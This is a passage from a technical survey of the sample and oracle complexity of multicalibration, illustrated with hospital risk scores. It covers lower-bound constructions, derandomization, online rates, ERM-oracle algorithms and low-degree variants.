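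Noarov, Ramalingam, Roth and Xie (2025) improved the dependence on ε. The bound of Gupta and colleagues allows a bias of order √(log|C|/n) at every score, however rarely the forecaster uses it, so the total over m scores is of order m√(log|C|/n). The new bound allows a bias of order √(π log|C|/n), apart from lower-order terms, at a score used for a share π of patients. The shares add up to 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total is of order √(m log|C|/n). With 20 scores, this reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5 for the same number of patients, or the number of patients needed for the same error by a factor of 20. Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025) independently found another algorithm with the same rate.

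### Rates in a common measure

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts most of the published rates to the averaged error ε. The rates below omit logarithmic factors, including log|C|. Noarov and Roth converted the ε^−6 entry.

| Algorithm | Year | Output | Labelled patients | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 2018 | Deterministic | ε^−7 | × 128 |
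| Gopalan and colleagues | 2022 | Deterministic | ε^−8 | × 256 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2022 | Randomized | ε^−4 | × 16 |
| Globus-Harris and colleagues | 2023 | Deterministic | ε^−10 | × 1,024 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | 2023 | Randomized | ε^−4 | × 16 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | 2023 | Deterministic | ε^−6 | × 64 |
| Noarov and colleagues, with a 2026 conversion | 2025–2026 | Randomized | ε^−3 | × 8 |
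| Noarov and Roth | 2026 | Deterministic | ε^−3 | × 8 |

Some of the large exponents come from converting other guarantees into a bound on total error. The algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues needs about log|C|/α² patients to bound the bias in each pair of group and score interval by α. As with the bound of Hu and colleagues, a total error of ε requires α = ε², so the rate is ε^−4. The algorithm of Gopalan and colleagues needs log|C|/α⁴ for a similar guarantee, which gives ε^−8. The algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues needs ρ^−5 patients to reduce its average of squared biases to ρ, and ρ must be ε², so the rate is ε^−10. Analyzing these algorithms directly in terms of total error might give smaller exponents.

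### Exponentially many sign patterns

With 20 scores there are about a million sign patterns, so 63 million groups produce 66 trillion tests. The auditor does not have to store a weight for each one. For a group g and a score v, let S_{g,v} be the group's total bias at that score so far, positive if the scores were too high. The total gain of a test is Σ σ_v S_{g,v}, so its weight is a product with one factor for each score:

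$$e^{\eta\sum_v\sigma_v S_{g,v}}=\prod_v e^{\eta\,\sigma_v S_{g,v}}.$$

Summing over the two signs at each score separately gives the group a total weight proportional to the product of 2cosh(ηS_{g,v}) over v. Within the group, the weighted average sign at score v is tanh(ηS_{g,v}), which is near +1 if v has been much too high there and near −1 if it has been much too low. Writing π(g) for the group's share of the total weight, the forecaster needs only

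$$c(v)=\sum_{g\in C}\pi(g)\,g(x)\tanh(\eta S_{g,v}).$$

The algorithm therefore keeps |C|·m running totals. Noarov and Roth use this factorization to train in time polynomial in |C| and 1/ε. The number of patterns is exponential in m, but it affects only the sample size, where its logarithm adds the term m ln 2.

In the hospital example, each patient belongs to 3,921,225 of the 63 million groups, one for each choice of four attributes. With 20 scores, a forecast takes about 78 million steps. Forecasts for 110,000 patients take about 9 trillion steps, or two and a half hours at a billion steps per second. The finished predictor is a bigger problem than the training time, because it uses the totals from a random point in training, and scoring a new patient takes time that grows with the number of groups. The 2018 predictor, by contrast, stores only the groups it corrected. For a fixed population,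 Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this growth by having the auditor draw a single test from the weights in each round. The forecaster's rule then depends only on the tests drawn so far, so the predictor stays small, but the method has the slower ε^−4 rate.

If there are too many groups to list, no general method computes the sum over groups efficiently, and later sections cover algorithms that use only an ERM oracle.

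### Why ε^−3 patients are necessary

Plain calibration on the whole population takes about ε^−2 patients, because a hospital can give everyone the average rate of illness and needs to estimate only that number. A small fixed number of groups does not change the exponent. The groups divide patients into at most 2^|C| cells by which groups they belong to, as A and B did in the four-cell example. Giving each patient the observed rate in their cell takes about 2^|C|·ε^−2 patients. For ε = 0.01, this is fewer than ε^−3 patients when there are at most six groups.

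A hard example therefore needs a number of groups that grows as ε shrinks, and groups that force the hospital to learn many separate rates. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, from April 2026, constructs one with about log⁴(1/ε) groups. It has R equally common types of patient, where R is about 1/ε up to a logarithmic factor, and the rates of illness rise like a staircase. The types come in pairs. The first type in each pair has a known rate, and the second has either the same rate or one that is higher by a small step of order 1/R. A hidden string of bits determines which pairs contain a step. With steps of 0.01, the string 1, 0, 0, 1 would produce these rates:

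| Pair | First type | Second type | Hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1 |

The hidden string comes from an error-correcting code, a set of strings in which any two differ in at least an eighth of their positions. The number of strings in the code grows exponentially with R. The proof shows that a multicalibrated predictor determines which string is in use.

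**A multicalibrated predictor is accurate.** Suppose the predictor gives some patients of every type a score of 0.36. Because the rates rise from type to type, this score is too high for all types in the first two pairs and too low for the rest. Adding the biases of the lower types and subtracting those of the higher ones gives the total absolute error at this score. This works for every score, but where the sign changes depends on the score.

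The moving threshold is a problem because ordinary multicalibration error uses one group for all scores. Every threshold therefore has to be close to a weighted sum of the same few groups, with small weights. Adding a group for every threshold would not be enough, since the auditor would need a different group at each score, as in swap multicalibration.

To achieve this, the construction cuts the ordered types into blocks of length 1, then separately into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. Any initial run of types can then be made from at most one block of each length. The first 13 types, for example, are a block of 8, a block of 4 and a block of 1. Each block gets a string of plus and minus signs, and any two strings for blocks of the same length are nearly uncorrelated. For each length, the types whose blocks have a plus in a given position form one group, and those with a minus form another.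 A short weighted sum of these groups reproduces any block almost exactly. The weights add up to about log R, so the predictor's average absolute error is at most 6(1 + log₂R) times its multicalibration error.

**An accurate predictor determines the string.** Two strings in the code give staircases that differ by a full step on at least a sixteenth of the types. If the predictor's average error is below 1/64 of a step, only one staircase is that close to it. The argument uses the predictor's average score for each type, so it also applies to randomized predictors.

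**Finding the string takes about R³ patients.** For a single type, telling apart two rates that differ by 1/R takes on the order of R² patients of that type, and about R/2 types have an unknown rate. Fano's inequality, a standard bound on how reliably one can identify a message from limited information, makes this argument precise. Since ε is about 1/R up to a logarithm, the hospital needs on the order of ε^−3 patients, up to logarithms.

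The constants are small. With rates between 1/4 and 3/4 and R = 1,024, the proof covers only errors below about 1.4 × 10^−8. The theorem therefore shows how the number of samples needed grows as ε shrinks, but it does not give the number of patients a hospital needs at ε = 0.05. Before this theorem, the best lower bound was ε^−5/2, which Gibbs and Tibshirani proved only for deterministic predictors.

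The other term of the upper bound, log|C|/ε², is also necessary for some collections, because multiaccuracy alone requires it. So ε^−3 + ε^−2·log|C| is the best possible bound over all collections, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε. For 63 million groups, the two terms are about equal at ε = 0.05, where 1/ε is 20 and ln|C| is 18. As ε shrinks further, the number of groups matters less. The exact rate is still open for collections with more than about log₂(1/ε) groups but fewer than the lower bound requires.

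### What the exponent counts

The upper bound has the form (number of distinct predictions)/ε². An ordinary score needs about 1/ε distinct values, so its bound is about 1/ε³. The April paper shows that, under mild conditions on the distribution, the exponent is also 3 for quantiles, such as the length of stay that 90% of patients do not exceed.

Predicting several linked quantities takes more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, consider a hospital that predicts the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. Some such quantities must be predicted together. If one type of patient always stays one day and another always stays two, the variance is zero for each type but 1/4 for an equal mixture, so no prediction of variance alone can be right for each type and for the whole population. Predicting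 the mean as well separates the two types. With k linked quantities there are about ε^−k possible predictions, and the paper proves that the required number of samples is of order ε^−(k+2) for k of at least 2, which is ε^−5 for the hospital's three quantities. Predicting probabilities for several classes raises the exponent in a similar way.

### Removing the randomness from the scores

Every ε^−3 algorithm before June 2026 returned a randomized predictor. Drawing one random score for each possible record in advance, and always using that score, makes the predictor deterministic. This works if no record is common. When a hospital never sees the same record twice, nobody can tell whether it drew the score in advance or at the time of the forecast. But if the hospital stores only a few coarse attributes, many patients can have identical records, and they would all get the same random score.

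Noarov and Roth show what goes wrong with only two records, each held by half the patients. Patients with record 1 never fall ill, and those with record 2 always do. A randomized predictor gives record 1 the score 1/3 with probability 2/3 and the score 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for record 2. Among patients who score 1/3, one third have record 2 and fall ill. Among those who score 2/3, two thirds do. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but fixing the scores in advance breaks it:

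| Fixed score for record 1 | Fixed score for record 2 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The best fixed assignment still has an error of 1/6. The randomized predictor needed each score to have exactly the right mixture of the two records, and no fixed assignment preserves that mixture.

In this example the hospital could use the observed rates, 0 and 1. That suggests estimating the rate directly for common records and tossing coins in advance for rare ones, but together the two methods don't cover every record. With coin tossing, a record with share p of the population adds noise with variance about p², and the total noise has to stay below ε in all |C|·2^m tests. If the number of groups is moderate, coin tossing therefore works only for shares below about ε³. Estimating a rate to within ε takes about ε^−2 patients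 with that record, so with a sample of ε^−3 patients, direct estimation works only for shares above about ε. For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, neither method covers records held by between 0.1% and 10% of patients. Covering them with a larger sample would take about ε^−5 patients.

Noarov and Roth replace the sharp division with confidence intervals. Their algorithm uses three separate samples:

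1. From the first sample, compute a confidence interval for the rate of illness of each record that appears more than once. Records that appear once or not at all get the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Play the game on the second sample, but allow each patient only scores in or near the interval for their record.
3. Sort the third sample in a fixed order, like words in a dictionary, and use it to cut the remaining records into finitely many cells. Draw one random seed for each cell and for each record in the first sample, and use the seed to fix the scores there.

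The restriction in step 2 does not hurt the forecaster, who only has to guard against rates that the interval allows. It also limits the noise from random scores for common records, where that noise would matter most. A record with share p appears about pn times in a sample of n patients, so its interval has a width of about 1/√(pn), up to logarithms. Its random score can vary only within that width, so it adds noise with a variance of about p² · 1/(pn) = p/n. Over all records the total is at most 1/n, whatever their shares. In the example with two records, the intervals shrink towards 0 and 1, so the scores can hardly vary.

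Step 3 handles records with measurements that can take infinitely many values, such as exact blood pressure. Two new patients with different records are unlikely to fall in the same cell, because the probability that no patient in a third sample of size s lies between them is at most 2/(s + 2).

The resulting predictor is deterministic and has error at most ε, with probability at least 2/3 over the training process. It needs on the order of

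$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{3}}+\frac{\log|C|}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

labelled patients, up to one further logarithmic factor. Before this result, the best rate for deterministic predictors was ε^−6. With the finite cover described earlier, an infinite collection of VC dimension d takes on the order of ε^−3 + d·ε^−2 patients, again up to logarithms. Scoring a patient still takes time polynomial in the number of listed groups.

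Removing randomness from a predictor can be much harder in related problems. Larsen and colleagues (2024) showed that it can be computationally hard when learning a single predictor that performs well on several populations at once. There, the same record can have different rates of illness in different populations. In multicalibration all groups come from one population, so each record has one true rate, and an interval around that rate is valid for every group.

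### Forecasts for patients in any order

Only the conversion to a predictor, not the game itself, requires patients to come from a fixed population. A hospital can therefore use the forecaster live even when rates change from week to week, as in an epidemic. Researchers then measure the total error over T patients, using their actual outcomes. The algorithm of Noarov and colleagues keeps this total to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The average error per patient is then about T^(−1/3), which corresponds to the ε^−3 rate.

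*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee error below order T^(2/3) over T patients, apart from logarithmic factors. In its hard example, each patient's record states their true probability of illness, a number on a grid of about T^(1/3) values. A forecaster who predicts this number would have no error on a fixed population, but the online measure counts chance deviations as error. With a million patients and 100 grid values, each value applies to 10,000 patients, and the number who fall ill typically differs from the expected number by about 40. The total error is then about 4,000, or 0.4 × T^(2/3).

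A forecaster might try to offset the chance errors by giving some patients slightly wrong scores. Three groups are enough to prevent this: patients whose score is well above their true probability, those whose score is well below it, and the rest. These groups depend on the forecast as well as the record. If groups can depend only on the record, the lower bound needs about log³T of them.

Plain calibration is easier online, though nobody knows its exact rate. Dagan and colleagues (2025) showed that the best possible total error lies between about T^0.544 and a rate slightly below T^(2/3). If the number of groups is fixed and group membership depends only on the record, a hospital can match this rate by running a separate copy of the algorithm for each of the 2^|C| cells.

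## The sample cost of using only an ERM oracle

The forecasting algorithms that need only ε^−3 patients keep running totals for every group on a list. A hospital that wants accuracy on all halfspaces, or on the 18 quadrillion combinations of up to ten attributes, cannot use them. It needs an algorithm that accesses the groups only through an ERM oracle, which returns the best group for a weighted list of patients. Until October 2026, the best algorithm of this kind needed on the order of ε^−7 labelled patients. Okoroafor then found one that needs about d/ε³ patients and d/ε⁶ oracle calls, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that can list the groups needs only about ε^−3 + d/ε² patients, and Okoroafor also proved that this gap in sample size is unavoidable for a wide range of d.

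### A learner for each sign pattern

In the forecasting game, the auditor spreads its weight over pairs of a group and a sign pattern, and the forecaster needs a sum over all the groups. An ERM oracle cannot supply this sum, but it can search the groups for one sign pattern at a time. Represent each group by a function g that equals +1 for members and −1 for everyone else, and fix a sign σ_v for each score v. If a patient with outcome Y receives the score v with probability q(v), the bet on group g gains g(X)·Z, where

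$$Z=\sum_v \sigma_v\,q(v)\,(v-Y).$$

The feedback Z is a number between −1 and 1 and is the same for every group. One oracle call, with the past values of Z as weights, therefore finds the group that has gained the most under this pattern.

Each sign pattern thus gives an online learning problem. Before each patient arrives, a learner picks a group, possibly at random, and then collects that group's gain. Its regret is the best single group's total gain minus its own. If every pattern has a learner with small regret, and the forecaster chooses scores that stop the learners from gaining anything, then no group can have gained much under any pattern, so the scores are multicalibrated.

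This plan has two obstacles. Online learning with an ERM oracle is hard in general, and the number of sign patterns is very large. A grid from 0 to 1 with spacing 1/K has K + 1 scores and so 2^(K+1) sign patterns, which is 2,097,152 for K = 20.

### The barrier for online learning

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied a learner that chooses among N experts in each round and has an oracle that instantly returns the best expert for any weighted mixture of rounds. They proved that the learner needs total time of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its average regret below 1/2, and they gave an algorithm that achieves this time. The exponential weights algorithm, which doesn't use the oracle, takes time of order N. When learning from independent samples, the same oracle reduces the time to order log N. For a collection of 2^100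 groups, √N is about 10^15 and log N is about 69.

Age thresholds, which are groups of the form "patients older than a", show how much an adversary gains by choosing the patients. The adversary first sends a 50-year-old and assigns the outcome that the learner thought less likely. If that outcome implies that the threshold is below 50, the next patient is 25, and otherwise 75. The adversary keeps halving the range in this way. The learner is wrong at least half the time, yet after every round some threshold agrees with all the outcomes.

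This power disappears when patients are drawn independently. If a fixed age threshold determines the outcomes, then after n patients the thresholds that still fit the data give different predictions only for ages between two neighbouring ages in the sample. The next patient's age falls in that gap with probability of order 1/n.

A hospital that learns from a fixed population is in the hybrid setting, which Lazaric and Munos introduced in 2009. Its patients are independent draws, but the feedback Z depends on the forecasts, which depend on everything that happened before, so the learner has to handle adversarial feedback.

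### Following a perturbed leader

In 2012 Lazaric and Munos asked whether a learner with an ERM oracle could match the best possible regret in the hybrid setting. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, showed that a simple algorithm does so up to logarithmic factors. Before each patient t, it adds random noise to the feedback from every earlier patient and calls the oracle once:

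$$g_t=\arg\max_{g\in C}\;\sum_{s<t}\big(Z_s+\tau\,N_{t,s}\big)\,g(X_s).$$

Each N_{t,s} is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and τ is 4√(ln n) for n patients, which is about 12 when n = 10,000.

The noise keeps the learner from switching groups too predictably. Suppose all patients have the same record, C contains only the groups "everyone" and "no one", and the feedback is 0.5, then alternates between −1 and 1. Without noise, the learner picks "everyone" after the first patient and loses 1 on the second, then switches to "no one" and loses 1 on the third. After 10,000 patients it has lost about 10,000, while always choosing the same group would have finished near zero. Noise with standard deviation 1 for each patient has a total standard deviation of 100 by then, far more than a lead of 0.5. The learner's choice is therefore almost random, and its expected total loss is only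 about 80.

Over n patients, the regret is of order √(dn), up to logarithmic factors. Regret builds up only when a new patient falls in the region where the nearly leading groups disagree. After t patients, this region contains about √(dt) of the sampled patients, or a fraction of about √(d/t), because the noise would usually have separated groups that disagreed on many more. Summing this fraction over n patients gives about 2√(dn).

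The hard step is showing that the region is also small in the population. The leading groups depend on the sampled patients through the adaptive feedback, so the usual bounds for a fixed set do not apply. Buzaglo and Hazan pick a random subset of the patients on whom the leading groups agree and show that it is still a fair sample. The best earlier learner with an ERM oracle, from 2024, had regret of order n^(3/4). With that learner, Okoroafor's algorithm would have needed on the order of ε^−6 patients.

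*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) covers cases between independent and adversarial patients. An adversary chooses each patient's distribution, but cannot make any set of records more than M times as likely as it is under a fixed distribution. The paper's learner has regret of order √(dn√M), while √(dn·log M) is possible with unlimited time. But if M ≥ d, any learner that uses only an ERM oracle and always picks a group in C needs more than about √(dM) steps to keep its regret well below √(n√(dM)), so the barrier returns gradually as M grows.

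### Replacing the sign patterns by a few tests

Okoroafor's algorithm replaces the 2^(K+1) sign patterns with fewer than 4(K+1) fixed ones, called tests, and runs one perturbed-leader learner for each. The tests are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows. For four scores, the matrix has four rows. The table shows what each row detects when a group has the biases at the top of the column:

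| Signs at the four scores | Biases 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, −0.02 | Biases 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| + − + − | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| + + − − | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| + − − + | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Sum of absolute biases | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The bottom row gives the group's multicalibration error, which only the pattern + + + − would reveal in both cases. The best test finds 0.06 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, which is half of the error in each. Adding the negative of each row lets a test catch −0.04 as well, and gives eight tests instead of 16 patterns.

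With four scores, the best test always finds at least half of the error. Squaring a row's result gives the squares of the four biases plus a product for each pair of scores. Averaged over the rows, the products cancel, because the two scores' signs agree in half of the rows and differ in the other half. The average squared result is therefore the sum of the squared biases, which is 0.0018 in the first case, so some row's result must be at least √0.0018 ≈ 0.042 in absolute value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square root of the sum of m squares is at least the sum of the absolute values divided by √m, so with m scores some test finds at least 1/√m of the error.

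Hadamard matrices of this type exist for every power of two. Writing one four times in a square and flipping all the signs in the bottom-right copy gives the next size up. For 21 scores, the algorithm uses 21 columns of the 32-row matrix. Including the negated rows, it has 64 tests instead of about two million patterns, and the best of them detects at least 1/√21, or 22%, of any group's error.

No fixed list of polynomially many tests can do much better. If all the biases have the same size and their signs are random, each test finds only about 1/√m of the total, and the best of N tests rarely finds more than a √(2·ln(4N)/m) fraction. This limits only proofs that use a fixed list of tests, and it does not by itself show that the hospital needs more patients.

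### Measuring errors at the mean forecast

The algorithm combines the 64 learners with exponential weights, giving more weight to tests whose learners have gained more. For a given record, the learners' choices then define a coefficient for each score. Roughly, the coefficient is positive if that score has been too high for similar patients. As in the listed case, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring scores between which the coefficient changes sign, and randomizes between them.

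In the earlier example, the coefficients were −0.6 at the score 0.25 and 0.2 at 0.35. The forecaster used 0.25 with probability 1/4 and 0.35 with probability 3/4, which left the auditor an average gain of 0.015. This gain comes from the distance between the two scores and can be as large as 1/(2K) for each patient. It does no harm in the listed case. But here the tests detect only part of the error, so the proof has to multiply everything the learners might gain, including this amount, by √(K+1). With K = 20, the product is up to 0.115, more than twice the total error for a hospital that aims for 0.05. Reducing it to 0.025 would take about 400 intervals instead of 20, and 20 times as many patients, because the number of patients grows in proportion to the number of scores. In general, K would have to be of order 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the number of patients would grow like ε^−4.

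Okoroafor avoids this by giving the learners feedback calculated at the mean μ of the forecast:

$$Z=(\mu-Y)\sum_v \sigma_v\,q(v).$$

In the example, μ is 0.325. The learners' combined gain is now (0.325 − Y) times the average coefficient. That average is 1/4 × (−0.6) + 3/4 × 0.2 = 0, so the combined gain is zero whether or not the patient falls ill.

The hospital still reports 0.25 or 0.35, so the error at the mean differs slightly from the error of the actual scores. The average distance between the reported score and the mean is 0.0375 in this example and at most 1/(2K) in general. The proof adds this distance after converting the test results into a multicalibration error, so the distance is not multiplied by √(K+1), and K of order 1/ε is enough.

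### How many patients and oracle calls

After n patients, no group has gained more than about √(dn) under any test. Multiplying by √(K+1), dividing by n and adding the difference between the reported scores and their mean gives an error of about

$$\frac{1}{2K}+\sqrt{\frac{(K+1)\,d}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With K of order 1/ε, both terms are of order ε when n is of order d/ε³. The bound has to hold for all the learners at once. Buzaglo and Hazan bounded only the average regret, so Okoroafor proved that the same bound holds with high probability. The oracle may also return a group slightly worse than the best one.

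To turn the forecasts into a predictor, the hospital averages the n forecasting rules, as it would with listed groups. The proof compares the groups in C with those in a finite cover, but the algorithm doesn't need to construct the cover.

The algorithm uses most of its oracle calls to estimate the coefficients. A perturbed-leader learner defines a probability distribution over groups, and the hospital can learn about this distribution only by sampling groups from it, with one oracle call per sample. The factor √(K+1) also multiplies the error of these estimates, so they must be accurate to about ε^(3/2). This takes about ε^−3 samples for each patient. With d/ε³ patients, the total is d/ε⁶ oracle calls. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 80,000 patients and 640 million oracle calls.

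The logarithms are also large. The regret bound contains log²n, which becomes log⁴n in the number of patients, and log⁴n exceeds 10,000 when n = 80,000. The theorem shows how the number of patients must grow as ε shrinks, but the bounds do not describe a practical method.

If a coarse score is enough, the hospital can run one learner for every sign pattern. This avoids the factor √(K+1), so about ε^−3 + d/ε² patients suffice, as with listed groups, but the number of oracle calls per patient grows like 2^(K+1). With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 11,000 patients with 2,150 oracle calls each, or 24 million calls in total. The bound for the Hadamard tests is 100,000 patients with about 1,000 calls each, or 100 million in total. With 100 intervals, however, running one learner per sign pattern would take more than 10^30 learners.

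To score a new patient, the hospital picks one of the stored rules at random and evaluates its roughly ε^−3 groups. For a deterministic score, it can use the confidence intervals and fixed random seeds of Noarov and Roth, which requires no more than about d/ε³ patients. The deterministic predictor also has to store about ε^−3 + d/ε² of the sampled records and needs a fixed way to sort records.

### Groups that the oracle never returns

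Using the oracle more cleverly cannot reduce the d/ε³ factor to ε^−3 + d/ε² when d is between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε. Okoroafor's lower bound shows that any learner that makes polynomially many oracle calls and has no other access to C needs about d/ε³ patients, up to logarithmic factors, even if it has unlimited time for other calculations. If d = ε^−2, such a learner needs about ε^−5 patients, while a learner that can list the groups needs about ε^−4. At ε = 0.01, these are 10 billion and 100 million patients.

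The proof hides a few revealing groups among many random ones. Patients fall into about 1/ε blocks, each with a number of types that is close to d up to logarithms. Every type has a true rate slightly above or slightly below the centre of its block, and hidden signs determine which. A small version has two blocks of four types:

| Block | True rates of its types | In the planted group? |
|---|---|---|
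| Centre 0.30 | 0.34, 0.26, 0.26, 0.34 | yes, no, no, yes |
| Centre 0.50 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.46, 0.46 | no, no, yes, yes |

The planted group contains the high-rate types of the first block and the low-rate types of the second. A predictor that gives everyone the centre of their block scores the first block 0.30, which is 0.04 too low for members of the group and 0.04 too high for the others. It scores the second block 0.50, where these errors are reversed. With members counted as +1 and others as −1, each block contributes 0.02 to the multicalibration error, for a total of 0.04, which equals the gap between each type's rate and the centre of its block.

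The collection also contains every group made up of whole blocks, so a multicalibrated predictor must keep its scores close to the centres. To satisfy the planted groups as well, it must follow most of the hidden signs. There are about d/ε types, and finding one sign from outcomes alone takes about 1/ε² patients of that type, so the learner needs about d/ε³ patients in total.

A learner that can list the collection needs fewer patients because it can check each planted group directly. The logarithm of the number of groups is of order d, so about d/ε² patients are enough to check them all.

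The learner cannot take this shortcut through the oracle, because C also contains about e^d random groups, up to a constant in the exponent. For every query that the learner can write down without knowing the hidden signs, some random group almost certainly has at least as large a weighted sum as every planted group, and the oracle returns the random one. This answer contains no information about the hidden signs, so the next query cannot depend on them either, and the same argument applies to it.

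The outcomes in the sample give the learner faint evidence about the signs. If the planted group contained the high-rate types in every block, this evidence would add up across blocks, and a query based on it might find the group. The construction prevents this by reversing the membership in randomly chosen blocks, as in the second row of the table, so that the evidence from different blocks tends to cancel in the oracle's weighted sum. The reversals don't change the multicalibration error, because each block has its own score and the error takes an absolute value at every score. A learner could try all the reversals, but their number is exponential in the number of blocks. This matches the upper bound, where the algorithm with a learner for every sign pattern needs fewer patients but makes exponentially many calls.

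The theorem limits what a learner can find out through the oracle. It is not a hardness result for any explicit collection, because a written description of the hard collection would reveal the planted groups. For a collection with a known description, such as halfspaces, an algorithm might use the description to reach ε^−3 + d/ε² in polynomial time, and Okoroafor leaves this open. The earlier results on halfspaces do concern an explicit collection, but they depend on unproven assumptions about lattices or about P and NP, which the oracle bound does not need.

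The constants are again so extreme that the full construction has at least one block only when ε is below about 0.000008. For d much smaller than 1/ε, the best known lower bound is still ε^−3, so the exact rate there is known only to within a factor of d.

### The cost of swap multicalibration

Even with unlimited computing time, it takes a learner about d/ε³ patients to achieve swap multicalibration, which lets the auditor choose a different group at each score. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee this with fewer patients for every collection of groups.

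The upper bound needs no sign patterns, because each score has its own group. The hospital runs exponential weights over the groups separately at each score, and chooses its forecasts as above. For each patient, the absolute errors at the different scores add up to at most 1, so the total regret is of order √(Kn·log|C|) instead of K√(n·log|C|). The hospital therefore needs about log|C|/ε³ patients, slightly fewer than the log^(3/2)|C|/ε³ in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*. For infinite collections, the hospital first builds a finite cover, and the running time becomes exponential in d. *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) had obtained a bound of about d/ε⁵.

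The lower bound uses blocks of types again, but this time half the types in each block have a rate above the centre and half below. The groups are all the age-style thresholds over the ordered types, plus groups that can split one block in any way but must include or exclude each other block as a whole. Suppose there are 20 blocks, the gap is 0.01, and the predictor gives every type the centre of its block. A single group can detect the errors in only one block, so the ordinary multicalibration error is 0.01/20 = 0.0005. A swap auditor picks a new group for each block and finds the full 0.01. To satisfy it, the learner has to find out whether the rate is above or below the centre for most of the d/ε types, which takes about 1/ε² patients per type. Ordinary multicalibration on this collection needs no data, because the learner is given the centres in the proof.

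For d = ε^−2, swap multicalibration takes about ε^−5 patients, compared with about ε^−4 for ordinary multicalibration with listed groups. But a learner limited to polynomially many oracle calls needs about ε^−5 patients for ordinary multicalibration too. The two sample sizes therefore differ only for learners that can access the groups another way or make far more calls.

With an ERM oracle, Okoroafor's algorithm for swap multicalibration needs about d/ε⁴ patients and d/ε⁷ oracle calls. It runs one perturbed-leader learner for each of the K + 1 scores. Each learner has regret of order √(dn) even if the forecaster rarely uses its score, so the total is about K√(dn). Exponential weights do better because their regret at a score depends on how much the forecaster uses that score.

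The bound for the perturbed leader no longer applies if each learner runs only on the patients who receive its score, a change that might otherwise reduce the number of patients needed. The forecaster chooses the scores using past outcomes, so the patients with a score of 0.3, for example, are not independent draws from the population. Nobody knows whether another algorithm can reach d/ε³ with polynomially many oracle calls. Rounding an ordinary multicalibrated predictor to a coarser grid would not help, because a swap error of ε requires an ordinary error of order ε², which takes about d/ε⁶ patients.

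### Other kinds of oracle

Several other algorithms search C with a stronger oracle, which usually lets them handle patients in any order. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) uses an online regression algorithm, which predicts each outcome before seeing it and has a total squared error close to that of the best function in C. The paper builds on the test from the section on boosting: a calibrated predictor is multicalibrated if no function in C improves on its constant score in any level set. A known reduction lets an ordinary online regression algorithm meet this requirement for each score separately.

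For linear functions, efficient online regression algorithms work on every sequence of patients. Using them gives an average error of order T^(−1/4) after T patients, in a measure based on squared biases. Garg and colleagues would have preferred an ordinary batch learner, but they cite Hazan and Koren's barrier as the reason this is impossible in general.

Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025) use a batch oracle that searches for the best group and the best signs together. Their algorithm's average error is also of order T^(−1/4) when patients come from a known finite set or the collection has a certain simplifying structure. The joint search can be much harder than ERM, since it is the same problem that makes the error of a given predictor NP-hard to estimate, even for some collections with a linear-time ERM oracle.

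Hu, Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025) assume an online learner for C that has small regret on every sequence of patients. With it, they achieve a total swap error of order T^(2/3). They avoid losing a factor of 1/ε because such a learner still works on the patients selected by a score. Lu and colleagues note that the method also covers quantities other than the mean, such as quantiles. Farina and Perdomo (2026) also start from an online learner that handles adversarially chosen patients.

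Assuming that such a learner exists rules out some simple collections. Age thresholds have VC dimension 1, and an ERM oracle for them takes a single pass through the sorted patients, so Okoroafor's algorithm can handle them. But if age can take any value, the halving strategy defeats every online learner, so the kind of learner that Hu and colleagues or Farina and Perdomo require does not exist for this collection.

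## Low-degree multicalibration and predictions over many classes

Multicalibration needs data from more patients than multiaccuracy because it controls the errors at every score within every group. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan and colleagues weaken this requirement by multiplying each patient's error by a simple function of the score instead of separating patients by score. This moderately reduces the number of patients needed when the outcome is yes or no, and reduces it far more when a hospital predicts which of many outcomes will occur.

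### Weighting the errors by functions of the score

Let w be a function that gives each possible score a weight between 0 and 1, and let W be a family of such functions. A predictor satisfies weighted multicalibration with error ε if, for every group g in C and every w in W,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,w(p(X))\,(Y-p(X))\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The choice of W determines how strong the condition is:

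| Weight functions | Condition |
|---|---|
| w(v) = 1 | Multiaccuracy |
| 1, v, v², ..., v^(k−1) | Degree-k multicalibration |
| All functions that never change faster than v does | Smooth multicalibration |
| 1 on an interval of width δ and 0 elsewhere, for each interval | Full multicalibration |

The degree counts powers of the prediction and is unrelated to polynomial regression on the patients' attributes. Degree 1 is multiaccuracy, and each additional degree adds one test per group.

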